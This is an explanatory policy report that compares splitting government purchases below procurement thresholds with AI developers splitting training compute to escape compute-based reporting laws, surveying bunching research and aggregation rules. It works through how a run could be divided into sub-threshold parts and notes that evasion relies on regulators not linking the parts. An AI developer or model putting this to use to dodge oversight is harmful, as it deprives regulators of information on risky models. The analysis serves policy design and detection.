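# Purchase splitting below reporting thresholds as a model for evading compute-based AI reporting rules

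## What is purchase splitting, and what do compute-based AI rules count?

Government purchasing rules get stricter as the price rises. A school can usually order a few boxes of paper from any shop, but a ministry that needs an office block has to advertise the contract, let firms compete for it and get senior officials to approve the choice. The stricter rules start to apply at a set price, called the threshold. Purchase splitting (or contract splitting) means dividing one purchase into several so that each part falls below the threshold.

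The International Anti-Corruption Resource Center (IACRC) gives an example of purchase splitting in *Potential Scheme*, a guide page for people who investigate fraud in development projects. A project needs labour and materials worth $200,000, and any contract over $100,000 requires competitive bids. An official writes one contract for the labour at $99,000 and another for the materials at $99,000. Neither requires bids, so the official can give both to a chosen supplier with little or no competition. The smaller contracts may also never reach the senior people who review large ones. IACRC adds that splitting can enable other schemes, such as kickbacks or payments to vendors that don't exist.

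Under IACRC's description, a series of small orders is a split purchase only if somebody arbitrarily divided what was originally a single purchase. If an office buys chairs in March and buys more in October because it unexpectedly hired ten people, it hasn't split a purchase. So an auditor can't tell from the invoices alone whether a purchase was split, and has to judge what the buyer needed and when the buyer knew it.

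Since 2023, governments have adopted similar rules for artificial intelligence, with thresholds set in arithmetic operations instead of money. A developer that trains a model with more than a certain number of operations has to notify a regulator, publish documents or report accidents. As in procurement, a developer could try to avoid the rules by splitting the training into pieces that each fall below the threshold. Whether that works depends mostly on whether the law counts each piece of computing separately or adds up everything that went into the finished model.

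### Training compute

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which a computer adjusts little by little while processing examples. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. It is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one step of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication. This total is easily confused with a chip's speed, which engineers measure in operations per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article on the case for these thresholds and their limits, compares the amount of compute to the distance a car has travelled and the chip's performance to the car's speed. A slow car can still cover a long distance if it drives for long enough.

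For language models there is a simple rule of thumb:

C = 6ND

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens in the training data, where a token is a word or a piece of one. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Producing a prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working backwards from the error to find how each parameter should change takes about four more. The formula ignores some smaller computations, and if a model uses only some of its parameters on each token, N should count only those. It's still accurate enough to predict which side of a threshold a run will fall on, unless the run is close to the threshold.

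For a model with 2 trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of training data, C = 6 × (2 × 10^12) × (2 × 10^13) = 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP. Halving the data would halve the compute. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) rely on the same proportionality and treat it as an advantage, since one number can replace separate limits on model size and data.

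Legislators want their rules to cover the models most likely to be dangerous, and they use compute as a proxy for capability. The main support for this proxy is research on scaling laws, which found that a model's prediction error falls fairly smoothly as training compute, parameters and data grow together. Specific abilities improve less smoothly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* gives the example of GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI. Its smaller versions scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, but performance jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP.

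The other reasons are practical. A developer can estimate the compute before training starts, which is impossible with a test of the finished model's abilities, and an outsider can check the figure afterwards. Large amounts of compute are also expensive, so a high threshold exempts universities and small companies.

The Commission itself calls the proxy imperfect. One weakness is that better algorithms get the same performance out of fewer operations. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* cites estimates that such improvements had the same effect as doubling the compute budget every nine months. At that pace, a run of 6 × 10^25 FLOP would match a run of 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP from a year and a half earlier, and its developer would fall below a threshold of 10^26 without splitting anything. The article concludes that a compute threshold should work as a filter that triggers a closer look, and that lawmakers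 should have a way to update it. It also points out that there is no agreed standard for measuring training compute. Most published estimates include only the final run of pre-training, the long first phase on broad data, and leave out test runs and later refinements. A law that refers to "training compute" without defining it therefore leaves unclear which of these stages count.

### The thresholds in law

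The United States set the first legal threshold of this kind in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 30, 2023, which required developers to report on models at or around 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order on entering office in January 2025, but the figure survived in state law. The law firm McDermott notes in *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* that the Illinois act's threshold mirrors the order's, and California and New York use the same number.

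The European Union's threshold is ten times lower. Under *Article 51* of the AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, the law presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" when the cumulative computation used for its training exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The Act classes such a model as a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk. A provider (the Act's word for whoever develops a model and puts it on the market) may argue that its model lacks these capabilities despite exceeding the threshold. The Commission may also place a model below the threshold in this class if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

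In the United States, California's SB 53 applies to a "frontier model", which the California Department of Technology's page *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, quoting the statute, defines as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A foundation model is trained on broad data and has general abilities that people can adapt to many tasks. More important for splitting, the operation count includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to a preceding foundation model. Fine-tuning means further training on narrower data, and reinforcement learning means further training by reward. The New York State Senate's text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures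 Act*, better known as SB 315, repeat this counting rule almost word for word.

These laws count operations per model, whereas a procurement threshold initially applies to a contract. A buyer has some freedom over how many contracts to write, but a developer has much less over how many models it ends up with. The laws may still have gaps, because somebody has to decide whose operations to count and which kinds of computation qualify.

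Of the four laws, only the EU's and California's have thresholds that apply as of early December 2026. The EU's duties for these models began in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2, 2026, according to the *General FAQ* on its guidelines. California's law took effect on January 1, 2026, as the law firm Davis Polk reported in *California Governor Signs Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley. Illinois's law was signed on July 6, 2026 and also takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's entry *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence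 Safety Measures Act (SB0315)*.

The three state laws also have a revenue threshold. A "large frontier developer" is one that, with its affiliates (companies under the same control), had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the heavy duties apply only to these firms. The table lists the main ones. Those for California come from the full text of the act in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws.

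| Law | Threshold | What crossing it obliges a developer to do | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | Notify the Commission within two weeks; evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model against theft | European Commission |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Publish a transparency report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Large developers also publish and follow a safety framework | AGORA |
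| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | More than 10^26 operations | As in California, but with 72 hours to report incidents. Large developers also file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the regulator's costs | New York State Senate |
| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027) | More than 10^26 operations | As in New York. From 2028 large developers also publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor every year | Illinois General Assembly |

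A developer that stays below the line would avoid these duties, as the official in IACRC's example avoids competitive bids. The benefit of avoiding them varies a lot. A small company that crosses 10^26 in California has to publish a report with its website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, languages, types of output and intended uses, and any restrictions on use. That gives it little reason to rearrange a training run that costs many millions of dollars. A large developer in Illinois faces yearly audits, and civil penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. In Europe, makers of free and open-source models have another reason to stay below the line, because the Act exempts them from some documentation duties only if their model is not in the systemic-risk class.

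These thresholds may change. The European Commission can amend the EU threshold, and California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 1, 2027, whether to update the state's definitions. It must consider, among other things, whether parties other than the developer could verify that a model is covered. This matters for splitting because a threshold that only the developer can check relies on the developer to be honest about what should be counted together.

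### Four purchases and four parts of a run

Suppose a public buyer needs equipment worth 240,000, and purchases above 100,000 require open competition. The buyer places four orders of 60,000. Similarly, a developer wants to train the model from the worked example above, at 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP, and splits the training into four parts of 6 × 10^25 FLOP, each with a quarter of the data.

In both cases, the whole is 2.4 times the threshold (California's, for the developer), and each order or part is 60 percent of it. No single order or part would trigger anything on its own.

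The same four parts would not avoid the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP, even if a regulator assessed each one separately, because each is six times too large. The developer would need at least 24 parts to bring each down to the threshold. Because a split that works under one law may not work under another, a company that sells the same model in California and Europe has to consider the lower threshold first.

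Splitting a training run differs from splitting a purchase because the parts of a run have to be connected. A buyer who divides an office equipment order into four can still use the first three deliveries if the last never arrives. A quarter of a training run produces only a partly trained model. To get the model it wanted, the developer must pass the parameters from one part to the next or have the parts exchange results while they run. That connection is evidence that the parts belonged to one job.

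### Compute structuring

Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance Is Likely Feasible*, use the term "compute structuring" for AI developers splitting or modifying computing workloads to avoid regulation. The term comes from banking, where structuring means breaking a large cash deposit into several small ones to avoid the reports that banks must file on large cash transactions. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service*, a policy paper on export controls written while Executive Order 14110 was still in force, had already borrowed the term. It recommended that the US government monitor computing below the reporting threshold, partly to notice "structuring techniques to avoid reporting". *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) had also taken a remedy from banking, proposing that companies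 renting out computing power should have to establish who their customers are, as banks do.

Training in stages, moving a job between data centres or training an old model further on new data counts as compute structuring only if the developer does it to get around a rule. Developers also have ordinary engineering reasons to do these things. Similarly, the auditor with the two orders for chairs has to work out why the buyer placed two.

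The definition covers both avoidance and evasion, which the law treats very differently. Avoidance means arranging one's affairs so that a rule doesn't apply, while evasion means breaking a rule that does apply, usually by hiding something. The same split can be either one, depending on how the rule is written.

If a law applied a 10^26 FLOP threshold to each computing job separately, the developer with four parts of 6 × 10^25 FLOP would not have to report. Splitting would then be avoidance, and the developer could explain the whole plan to the regulator without any legal risk. If the law instead adds up all the computation that goes into one model, the total passes 10^26 FLOP during the second part, and the duties apply from then on at the latest. Splitting does not change those duties, so it can help only if nobody finds out that the four parts produced one model, and a developer that relies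 on this is evading the law. California's definition, which adds up the computation from the original run and later modifications, is much closer to this second kind of law, at least while one developer does all the work.

Whether the buyer with four orders of 60,000 has broken the procurement rules also depends on what the rules count. The buyer has broken them if they count the value of the whole need, but has found a gap in them if they count only the value of each contract.

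Avoidance and evasion also need different remedies. Lawmakers can prevent avoidance by redrafting the rule so that it adds the parts together. A better definition does little by itself against evasion, because the evader is already breaking the existing rule. The regulator needs a way to find out which pieces of computing belong to the same model.

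## How often do buyers split purchases, and why?

Officials who split a purchase to avoid competitive bidding rarely record it, and nobody keeps a register of split purchases, so economists have to estimate how common the practice is from databases of ordinary contracts. If officials adjust their purchases to stay below a threshold, there should be unusually many contracts just below it and unusually few just above, a pattern economists call bunching.

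### The bunching method

The economist starts by sorting contracts into narrow price bands and counting the contracts in each. Cheap contracts usually outnumber expensive ones, so the counts fall fairly smoothly as the price rises. The next step is to estimate what the counts would be if the threshold didn't exist. To do this, the economist leaves out the bands near the threshold, fits a smooth curve to the rest, and uses the curve to predict how many contracts the missing bands should hold. The difference between the actual and predicted counts is the number of extra contracts. Dividing it by the normal size of a band gives the "excess mass":

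excess mass = (actual contracts just below the threshold − predicted contracts there) ÷ (average predicted contracts per band)

This assumes the counts would be smooth without the threshold, which may be wrong. People like round numbers, and thresholds tend to be round. A buyer might budget exactly 100,000 for a job without knowing that any rule starts there.

If a reform introduced the threshold, an economist can use the counts from before the reform instead of a fitted curve. This helps separate a pile-up caused by the rule from one caused by round numbers, which would already appear in the old data. The comparison assumes that buyers' needs stayed about the same and that buyers didn't delay purchases until the new rule took effect.

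The table uses invented counts to compare the year before a country introduces a threshold of 100,000 with the year after.

| Contract price | Contracts before | Contracts after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000–60,000 | 140 | 180 | +40 |
| 60,000–70,000 | 130 | 130 | 0 |
| 70,000–80,000 | 120 | 120 | 0 |
| 80,000–90,000 | 110 | 110 | 0 |
| 90,000–100,000 | 100 | 150 | +50 |
| 100,000–110,000 | 90 | 40 | −50 |
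| 110,000–120,000 | 80 | 60 | −20 |
| 120,000–130,000 | 70 | 70 | 0 |

The band just below the threshold has 50 extra contracts, so the excess mass is 50 ÷ 100 = 0.5. Officials in this country produced them by lowering the estimated price of 50 purchases that would have cost slightly more than 100,000. They also split 20 purchases of 110,000 to 120,000 in half, which produced 40 contracts of 55,000 to 60,000. An economist who looks only at the band just below the threshold will miss those 40 contracts.

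Bunching is evidence that officials manipulate prices, but it's a poor measure of splitting. A buyer who splits a 240,000 purchase into four orders of 60,000 adds no orders just below a threshold of 100,000.

### How much bunching there is

In July 2006, a change in Czech procurement law let public bodies invite at least five firms of their choice to bid on purchases below certain new thresholds, instead of opening the competition to everyone. The thresholds applied to the estimated value of a purchase, and the public bodies made the estimates themselves. Palguta and Pertold examined more than 45,000 Czech procurements from 2005 to 2010, worth about $52 billion, in *Manipulation and Active Waste in Public Procurement* (2015), a draft of a study that a journal published in 2017.

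Construction had 581 more contracts just below the threshold than the fitted curve predicted. This is an excess mass of 9.35, meaning the extra contracts would normally fill more than nine price bands. The excess mass was 3.0 for services and 2.0 for goods. Altogether, the extra contracts made up about 11 percent of those that public bodies awarded under the new simplified procedure.

The timing fits the reform. For services, the excess mass was almost exactly zero in 2005 and about 3.2 in 2007. Construction showed some sign of excess mass before the reform, but too little to distinguish from chance, and it had roughly quadrupled by 2007. When Palguta and Pertold compared against the pre-reform counts instead of the curve, the count in the last band below the threshold had still grown by 156 percent for construction, 113 percent for goods and 182 percent for services. These effects are smaller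 than the curve alone suggested, which is a reason to be careful with studies that have no reform to compare against.

They also checked whether Czech public bodies happened to need many building projects of about that size. If so, the spike should have moved as construction prices changed, but it stayed at the legal threshold between 2007 and 2010.

Italy had two such thresholds for public works, at €200,000 and €300,000, below which public bodies could more easily restrict bidding to firms they had invited. In *Procurement with Manipulation*, Coviello, Guglielmo and colleagues (2022) studied 35,100 works from 2000 to 2005 and found about 400 extra contracts below the first threshold and 253 below the second, together just under 2 percent of the sample. The excess masses were 0.88 and 1.24, but these can't be compared directly with the Czech figures because excess mass depends on how wide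 the economist makes the price bands.

The Italian bunching came mainly from bodies whose heads the central government appoints, such as ministries and the national road authority. Coviello and colleagues found none among municipalities and provinces, whose leaders voters elect. They suggest this is because elected leaders fear a scandal before the next election. The two groups also differ in other ways, for example in that 75 percent of the officials who ran auctions for bodies with appointed heads had a degree, compared with 49 percent for those with elected leaders. But when the researchers had an algorithm choose among more than 100 variables, having an appointed head was still a key predictor of manipulation. Cavalieri also found less manipulation where political pressure was stronger, in a study of a later Italian reform, from 2016 (*Third parties’ opportunism and renegotiations in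 public contracts*).

In Sweden, too, a few buyers account for much of the bunching. *Buyer Heterogeneity in Public Procurement* (FREE Policy Briefs, 2015) reports that central administrations buying in Stockholm, Gothenburg and Malmö accounted for most of the bunching in goods and services. *Bunching below thresholds to manipulate public procurement* (2019) uses data from across the European Union and estimates that 10 to 13 percent of the authorities it examined were likely keeping their cost estimates just below thresholds.

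US federal agencies face fewer rules and less oversight when a purchase falls below a certain threshold. Carril (2021), in *Rules Versus Discretion in Public Procurement*, used a change in that threshold to study how agencies respond, and found substantial bunching there as well. The stricter rules also discouraged some purchases. This complicates the method, because a gap above the threshold can include purchases that were never made as well as purchases that officials made smaller.

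### Splitting a purchase or lowering its price

Colombia is a good place to separate splitting from other manipulation because its law sets different thresholds for similar buyers, sorting national public bodies into five categories by annual budget. In 2019, a body with a budget just under $30.84 million had to use a more complicated kind of auction for purchases above $7,112, while one with a slightly larger budget could use the simplest auction up to $11,430. *Contract Shifting vs. Contract Splitting in Public Procurement* (Ivars and Olave Cruz, 2025) uses the bodies with larger budgets to estimate what the others would have bought without the $7,112 threshold. It makes the same comparison between the other categories, using about 116,000 contracts from 2018 to March 2024.

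Contract splitting differs from "contract shifting", which means lowering the estimated value of a single purchase. An official who expects something to cost $7,250 can shift the contract by writing down $6,900, or split it by placing two orders of $4,000. Only splitting is illegal in Colombia. Shifting changes contract values slightly but not the number of contracts, so the extra contracts below the threshold should roughly equal the missing ones above it. Splitting increases the number of contracts, and the smaller contracts can fall anywhere below the threshold.

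At the lower of Colombia's two thresholds, Ivars and Olave Cruz found 931 extra contracts below and 889 missing above, which looks like buyers moving contracts under the threshold. To search for split purchases directly, they treated contracts as pieces of one purchase if the same buyer issued them within seven days, for the same type of purchase, with values within 30 percent of each other and durations that differed by less than a week. Only 124 of the 931 extra contracts, or about 13 percent, met these criteria.

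That number could be too high or too low. Ivars and Olave Cruz call their search rule naive because a careful official could evade it by making the pieces unequal or spreading them over the year. The rule can also flag innocent buyers, since an office may have two similar needs in one week.

The pattern was different at the higher threshold, which is ten times the lower one. There were 87 extra contracts below it and 154 missing above it. Ivars and Olave Cruz think that officials split some of the missing purchases into much smaller pieces and gave up on others. They infer this from the difference between the two numbers, because their search rule didn't find an excess of split contracts near the higher threshold. That is partly because buyers in the comparison group seem to have been splitting purchases too.

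When a reform elsewhere lowered the price below which officials could award contracts at their own discretion, economists found that buyers manipulated prices to keep that discretion, mostly by splitting large contracts into smaller ones. Such a reform makes purchases between the new and old limits subject to the competition rule, so researchers can study manipulation by comparing purchases in that range before and after the change.

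The results probably differ partly because an extra contract takes more work in some countries than in others. In Colombia even the simplest procedure is an auction open to any firm, so an official who splits one contract into four has to run four auctions. An official who can simply choose a supplier has much less work to do for each extra contract. For this reason, Ivars and Olave Cruz expect less splitting in Colombia than in countries with direct purchase.

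### Favouritism or better purchasing

An official might stay below a threshold because the simpler procedure lets the office get a good supplier quickly, or because it saves the official work, even if the office ends up paying more. The official may also want a particular firm to win, perhaps in return for a bribe. All three motives produce the same bunching, so to tell them apart, economists have to look at who wins the contracts and how the work turns out.

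Palguta and Pertold looked at companies with untraceable owners. Until 2014, Czech companies could issue bearer shares, which belong to whoever holds the paper. No register recorded the holders, so an official could secretly own a company and award it contracts. After the reform, the probability that such a company won a construction contract just below the threshold roughly tripled, rising by about 3 percentage points. For services, the probability rose by a little over 1 percentage point, and for goods it did not change significantly. *Manipulation of procurement contracts* (Palguta and Pertold, 2017), the published version, also reports the threefold rise.

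In the draft, construction contracts just below the threshold cost 8.9 percentage points more, relative to the official's estimate, when they went to anonymous companies than when they went to other firms. For services, the difference was 6.3 points.

This is fairly strong evidence of favouritism. Saving time doesn't explain why officials would prefer companies that hide their owners, and Palguta and Pertold found that these companies tended to be smaller and younger than others. However, a threefold rise of 3 percentage points implies that anonymous companies still won only about one in twenty of these construction contracts. Some of the other winners may also have had friends in office, but Palguta and Pertold had no way to identify them.

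The research on the lowered threshold is more directly about splitting, and it also points to favouritism. An honest official might want the freedom to choose a builder known for good work, because a contract can't specify everything a buyer cares about. It can state the thickness of a road surface, for example, but it's harder to require the builder to be careful. The economists tested whether officials split contracts to get better work in this way, and found no evidence that they did.

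Three other findings in the same research fit favouritism better. Split contracts were more likely to go to sellers with signs of favoured treatment, less transparent buyers manipulated more, and suppliers performed slightly worse on split contracts. If competent officials were splitting purchases mainly to get around bad rules, we would expect split contracts to go better than others. None of these findings proves that a particular official was corrupt.

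Studies of manipulation in general have found similar problems elsewhere. Coviello and colleagues describe a study by Szucs, which found higher prices for goods and services in Hungary and more contracts going to inefficient, politically connected suppliers. In the EU-wide data, *Bunching below thresholds to manipulate public procurement* found that authorities likely to be manipulating their estimates paid 18 to 28 percent more on contracts below the thresholds.

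Yet manipulation had mostly good results in Italy. Coviello and colleagues found that manipulated works run by appointed bodies took less time, with shorter delays and smaller cost overruns. The winning firms were less likely to default on their debts. There were fewer bidders, and the effect on price discounts was mixed. The same firms also won more often, which could equally mean that officials played favourites or that they rehired builders who had done a good job. When a reform moved the threshold in 2006, manipulation fell and the results got worse, especially for the appointed bodies.

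The Italian evidence shows that breaking the rule often did the public less harm than following it, but not that the officials were honest. Coviello and colleagues point out that an official can take a bribe from the best firm for the job, and their results are consistent with this.

Carril reaches a similar conclusion about the United States, where contracts under closer scrutiny performed worse after the award. Carril's model suggests that the stricter rules prevented only a modest amount of waste relative to the cost of compliance, and that the best threshold was substantially higher than the one in force.

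In Colombia, Ivars and Olave Cruz found little harm from manipulation at the lower threshold. It had no clear effect on the number of bidders, repeat winners or the length of contracts, although the estimates varied a lot with the statistical model. Since every purchase goes through an auction, officials have less opportunity to pick a friend's company. Many officials seem to have been in a hurry, because manipulation at this threshold was almost twice as common in the last quarter of the year as in the second or third, when they still had plenty of time to spend the budget.

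The findings differ partly because the researchers had different data. Coviello and colleagues had data on delays and cost overruns, and they note that the Czech and Hungarian studies did not. An invited builder who charges more but finishes on time will look worse in a study of prices and better in a study of delays.

The countries also differ in how well they supervise procurement. Coviello and colleagues cite a comparison of procurement laws by Bosio and colleagues, which found that the effects of rules and discretion depend heavily on a country's institutions. Italy has some of the strictest procurement rules in the world and monitors its officials closely, so avoiding a rule there may mostly save pointless work. In the Czech Republic at the time, one of the two supervisory bodies couldn't impose penalties and the other was known for being passive, so an official with more freedom had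 more chance to abuse it.

Researchers often evaluate a rule by comparing cases just below the threshold with cases just above it, assuming that they are otherwise alike. Palguta and Pertold point out that manipulation breaks this assumption. If officials choose which contracts go below the threshold, the two groups were different from the start, and a simple comparison will mix the effect of the rule with the effect of that choice.

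### When splitting pays

Buyers can only split purchases that can be divided. Chairs are easy to buy in batches, but half a bridge is useless, and a training run is more like the bridge. In Colombia, some contracts stayed just above the higher threshold despite the extra work, and Ivars and Olave Cruz think this is partly because certain purchases are hard to divide. There is little other evidence on this point. In the Czech data, goods had less bunching than construction, even though goods are generally easier to divide. Palguta and Pertold suggest that construction contracts are harder to specify exactly, so officials have more room to adjust the estimate. That would make shifting easier, but it has little bearing on splitting.

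The second condition is that dividing the purchase must be cheap. Ivars and Olave Cruz have a simple model of this. Suppose n firms bid in the simplest kind of auction, and their costs are spread evenly between zero and the full value of the purchase. The buyer can then expect to pay 2/(n + 1) of the value and to keep the rest as a gain. An official who is already placing one order at the threshold value k gains from adding another of the same size if

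k × (n − 1)/(n + 1) > t

where t is the cost to the buyer of running one more simple auction. With five bidders, the gain is two thirds of k. If each auction takes staff time worth 1,000, splitting beats shifting once the threshold is above 1,500. Below that, an extra order is too small to justify another auction, and the official does better to lower the estimate on a single contract. The model also assumes that all the simple auctions together cost less than one complicated auction. Without that, there would be little reason to split.

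Under the model, raising a threshold encourages officials to split rather than shift. Portugal may provide a test. Miranda Law Firm's *Revision of the Public Procurement Law* (2026) reports that a decree of September 4, 2026 significantly raised the limits for awarding contracts directly or asking only selected firms for quotes. Total splitting could still fall, though, because many purchases that officials used to have reason to split will now be below the limits.

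Splitting is also easier where records are poor. In Colombia, Ivars and Olave Cruz could search for split purchases because a compulsory electronic system recorded the buyer, date, type, value and duration of each contract. Even large databases often leave out small contracts. The Italian data covered only works above €150,000, and the Czech data had a minimum of 2 million koruna, which rose to 6 million for construction in 2006. A purchase split into small enough pieces would not appear in these databases. Paltseva and Spagnolo (2015), in *Public Procurement Thresholds in Sweden*, found signs of bunching but couldn't measure its effects on prices or efficiency because Sweden's data were too limited, and they called for the country to collect more.

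Finally, crossing the threshold has to burden the official enough to make splitting worth the trouble. In Colombia, the simplest auction takes about two weeks on average, the next kind four and the most demanding nine. An official with five weeks left in the budget year can't finish the longest procedure in time. Italy's appointed bodies bunched more at €300,000 than at €200,000, with excess masses of 5.79 and 2.67. The rules also seem to have changed more at the higher threshold. To invite bidders for a work above €300,000, a body needed a disaster or similarly extreme reason, had to justify itself to the anti-corruption authority, and had to invite at least 15 firms instead of five. One would expect more bunching where the rules change more, but two thresholds are too few to establish a pattern.

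## How do procurement and cash-reporting rules add the parts back together?

If buyers can escape a rule by dividing a purchase, lawmakers can add an aggregation rule, which requires buyers to count the parts together. Its drafters must decide whether the buyer's intention matters or only the effect of the split, over what period purchases count together, which buyers count as one, and what makes several purchases a single purchase.

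The European Union's main aggregation rule is Article 5 of Directive 2014/24. The directive requires EU-wide competition once a purchase reaches a certain value. Since January 1, 2026, a European Commission regulation has set that value at €140,000 for goods and services bought by central government, €216,000 for those bought by regional and local bodies, and €5,404,000 for building works. The WTO's *Revised Agreement on Government Procurement* commits its members to open their larger public contracts to one another's companies, and it has its own clause on dividing purchases.

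The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) lets US federal agencies use shorter procedures for purchases up to a limit called the simplified acquisition threshold. A notice in the Federal Register (2025) raised that limit from $250,000 to $350,000.

### Intention or effect

Under the WTO agreement, a buyer may not divide a procurement "with the intention of" excluding it from the agreement. Other rules use almost the same words, including the UK Government's *UK India CETA Chapter 15 Government Procurement*, a chapter of a trade agreement, and the European Central Bank's (2016) rules for its own purchasing. An investigator who applies such a clause has to establish why the buyer placed separate orders. Unless an email or other record states the reason, the investigator has to infer it from the pattern of orders.

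Article 5 of the EU directive tests both intent and effect. A buyer may not choose a method of valuing a purchase with the intention of keeping it outside the directive, and may not subdivide a purchase "with the effect of" keeping it outside unless objective reasons justify this. To prove unlawful subdivision, an investigator therefore has to show that there was one purchase and that dividing it brought the parts below the threshold, and the buyer's good faith is no defence.

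The difference between the two sentences makes sense because every buyer has to pick a valuation method, whereas nobody has to subdivide a purchase. Reasonable valuation methods can give different answers, so a low result proves little by itself. The EU's previous directive, from 2004, was less clear about subdivision because it banned subdividing a purchase "to prevent its coming within the scope" of the directive, which a defendant could read as a test of purpose.

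American procurement law restricts splitting a purchase based on the buyer's purpose. A federal statute, 41 U.S.C. 1901, bans dividing a purchase above the simplified acquisition threshold into smaller ones to use the simplified procedures. For many years the Federal Acquisition Regulation repeated the ban in Part 13, which told officials not to break down requirements "merely to" use those procedures or to avoid the rules for purchases above a much lower limit. An official who placed two orders partly because two offices needed delivery in different months could argue that the split wasn't "merely" to avoid the rules.

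The government rewrote Part 13 in 2025, and according to PubKGroup it now covers only non-commercial products and services, meaning things an agency can't buy on the ordinary market. The simplified procedures for commercial purchases, such as office chairs, are now in Part 12. According to SmallGovCon's *FAR 2.0 Update*, they let an official buying below the threshold ask suppliers directly for quotations, apparently without advertising. The ban on splitting still applies because it is in a statute, 41 U.S.C. 1901, which an agency can't repeal by editing a regulation. *FAR Overhaul*, the official text of the new part, cites that statute among the laws it implements.

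### The period

Article 5 sets no time limit for adding up the parts of a single planned purchase. If a planned building project or purchase of similar goods may lead to several contracts, which the directive calls lots, the buyer has to add up their value. The 2004 directive required this only for contracts awarded "at the same time". The 2014 directive dropped those words, so a buyer can no longer avoid this rule by awarding the lots months apart.

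Other purchases, such as printer paper, recur without any overall plan. For these, the buyer can add up similar contracts from the past 12 months or financial year, adjusting the total where possible for changes it expects over the next 12 months. Alternatively, it can estimate the contracts it will award in the 12 months after the first delivery. The WTO agreement has a similar rule for recurring contracts.

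The two options can give different totals. Suppose a city council spent €60,000 on furniture last year and expects to spend €240,000 this year, in four orders. Looking forward, the total is above the €216,000 threshold. Looking back, it is €60,000, unless the council adjusts it for the expected increase. If the council uses last year's total and skips the adjustment, an investigator may have to prove that it chose that method to avoid the directive, even though the effect test was supposed to remove the question of intention.

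Buyers can also spread their orders out. A council that orders €60,000 of furniture every five months never places more than three orders in any 12 months, so its 12-month total never exceeds €180,000 and it stays below the threshold indefinitely. This is lawful if the orders meet separate needs that come up from time to time. If the council planned them together from the start, they are lots of one purchase, and their values are added together even if the orders span more than 12 months.

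The US ban has no fixed period, so officials cannot avoid it just by splitting a purchase across two periods. But they also have no safe rule of thumb for how far apart two orders must be to count as separate purchases.

### Which buyers count as one

A large city may have a transport department, a parks department and fifty schools, all of which buy furniture. Under Article 5, the city must by default add up the purchases of all its units. However, a "separate operational unit" that is independently responsible for its own procurement, or for certain categories of it, may count only its own purchases.

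Under the directive's preamble, a unit such as a school or kindergarten counts as independent if it runs its own procurement procedures, decides what to buy, signs the contract and pays from its own budget. A city department that only handles the paperwork doesn't qualify. If four independent schools each buy furniture for €60,000, each purchase is well below the threshold. If the city's education office decides on all four orders and pays for them, the value counted against the threshold is €240,000.

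This exception is practical, because a head teacher who needs thirty desks shouldn't have to find out what every other school in the city is buying. It also gives the city some control over whether it applies, since the city decides how independent its schools are. The boundary has caused enough difficulty that Sweden's competition authority, Konkurrensverket (2017), published a study of it, which covers what makes a unit separate and who bears the burden of proof.

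The EU may soon change this rule. On September 9, 2026, the European Commission proposed a regulation to replace the 2014 directive and two related ones. A draft had leaked in July with the Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum*. In that draft, an authority counts as one buyer even if several of its administrative units run the procedure, and the article on estimating values drops the exception for separate operational units.

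The article also drops the explicit ban on subdividing. Instead, the buyer has to count the most it will spend "on the satisfaction of the need", however many suppliers share the work. The total would then depend more on how the need is defined. The final text may be quite different, because the European Parliament and the member states' governments still have to negotiate it. Jones Day's *Commission Proposes EU Public Procurement Act* (2026) describes adoption as unlikely before late 2027.

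### What makes several purchases one

For building works, the EU Court of Justice asks whether the parts together serve one economic and technical function. It set out this test in *Commission v France* (C-16/98), a 2000 case about dozens of separate contracts that local bodies in the Vendée had put out for extending the power supply and street lighting.

The Court held that the power supply works were a single work because the local networks were connected to one another and together brought electricity to consumers across the region. It didn't add up the street lighting contracts across the region, because one town's street lights can work without the next town's. It also held that having one buyer, or one contractor able to do the whole job, can support a finding that works are a single work but can't decide the question, so a single work can have several buyers.

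Germany later argued in *Commission v Germany* (C-574/10) that this test should apply only to construction. The town of Niedernhausen was renovating a public hall in stages, and for each stage it had signed a separate contract for architectural services with the same engineering firm. It had never invited firms from other EU countries to compete. Germany said in its defence that the town had staged the project for budgetary reasons and that the stages involved different building work.

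The Court rejected this in 2012. It applied the test of economic and technical function to the services as well, and found that the architects were doing essentially the same job throughout, planning and supervising the renovation of one building. A project spread over several budgets still counts as one project.

The test works less well for goods, because goods such as chairs don't have to be connected to one another to be useful. For goods, the criteria in the directive's preamble are whether the products have identical or similar uses and whether a typical supplier would carry them all. Office furniture is one of its examples, so desks and chairs would count together, but desks and printers probably wouldn't.

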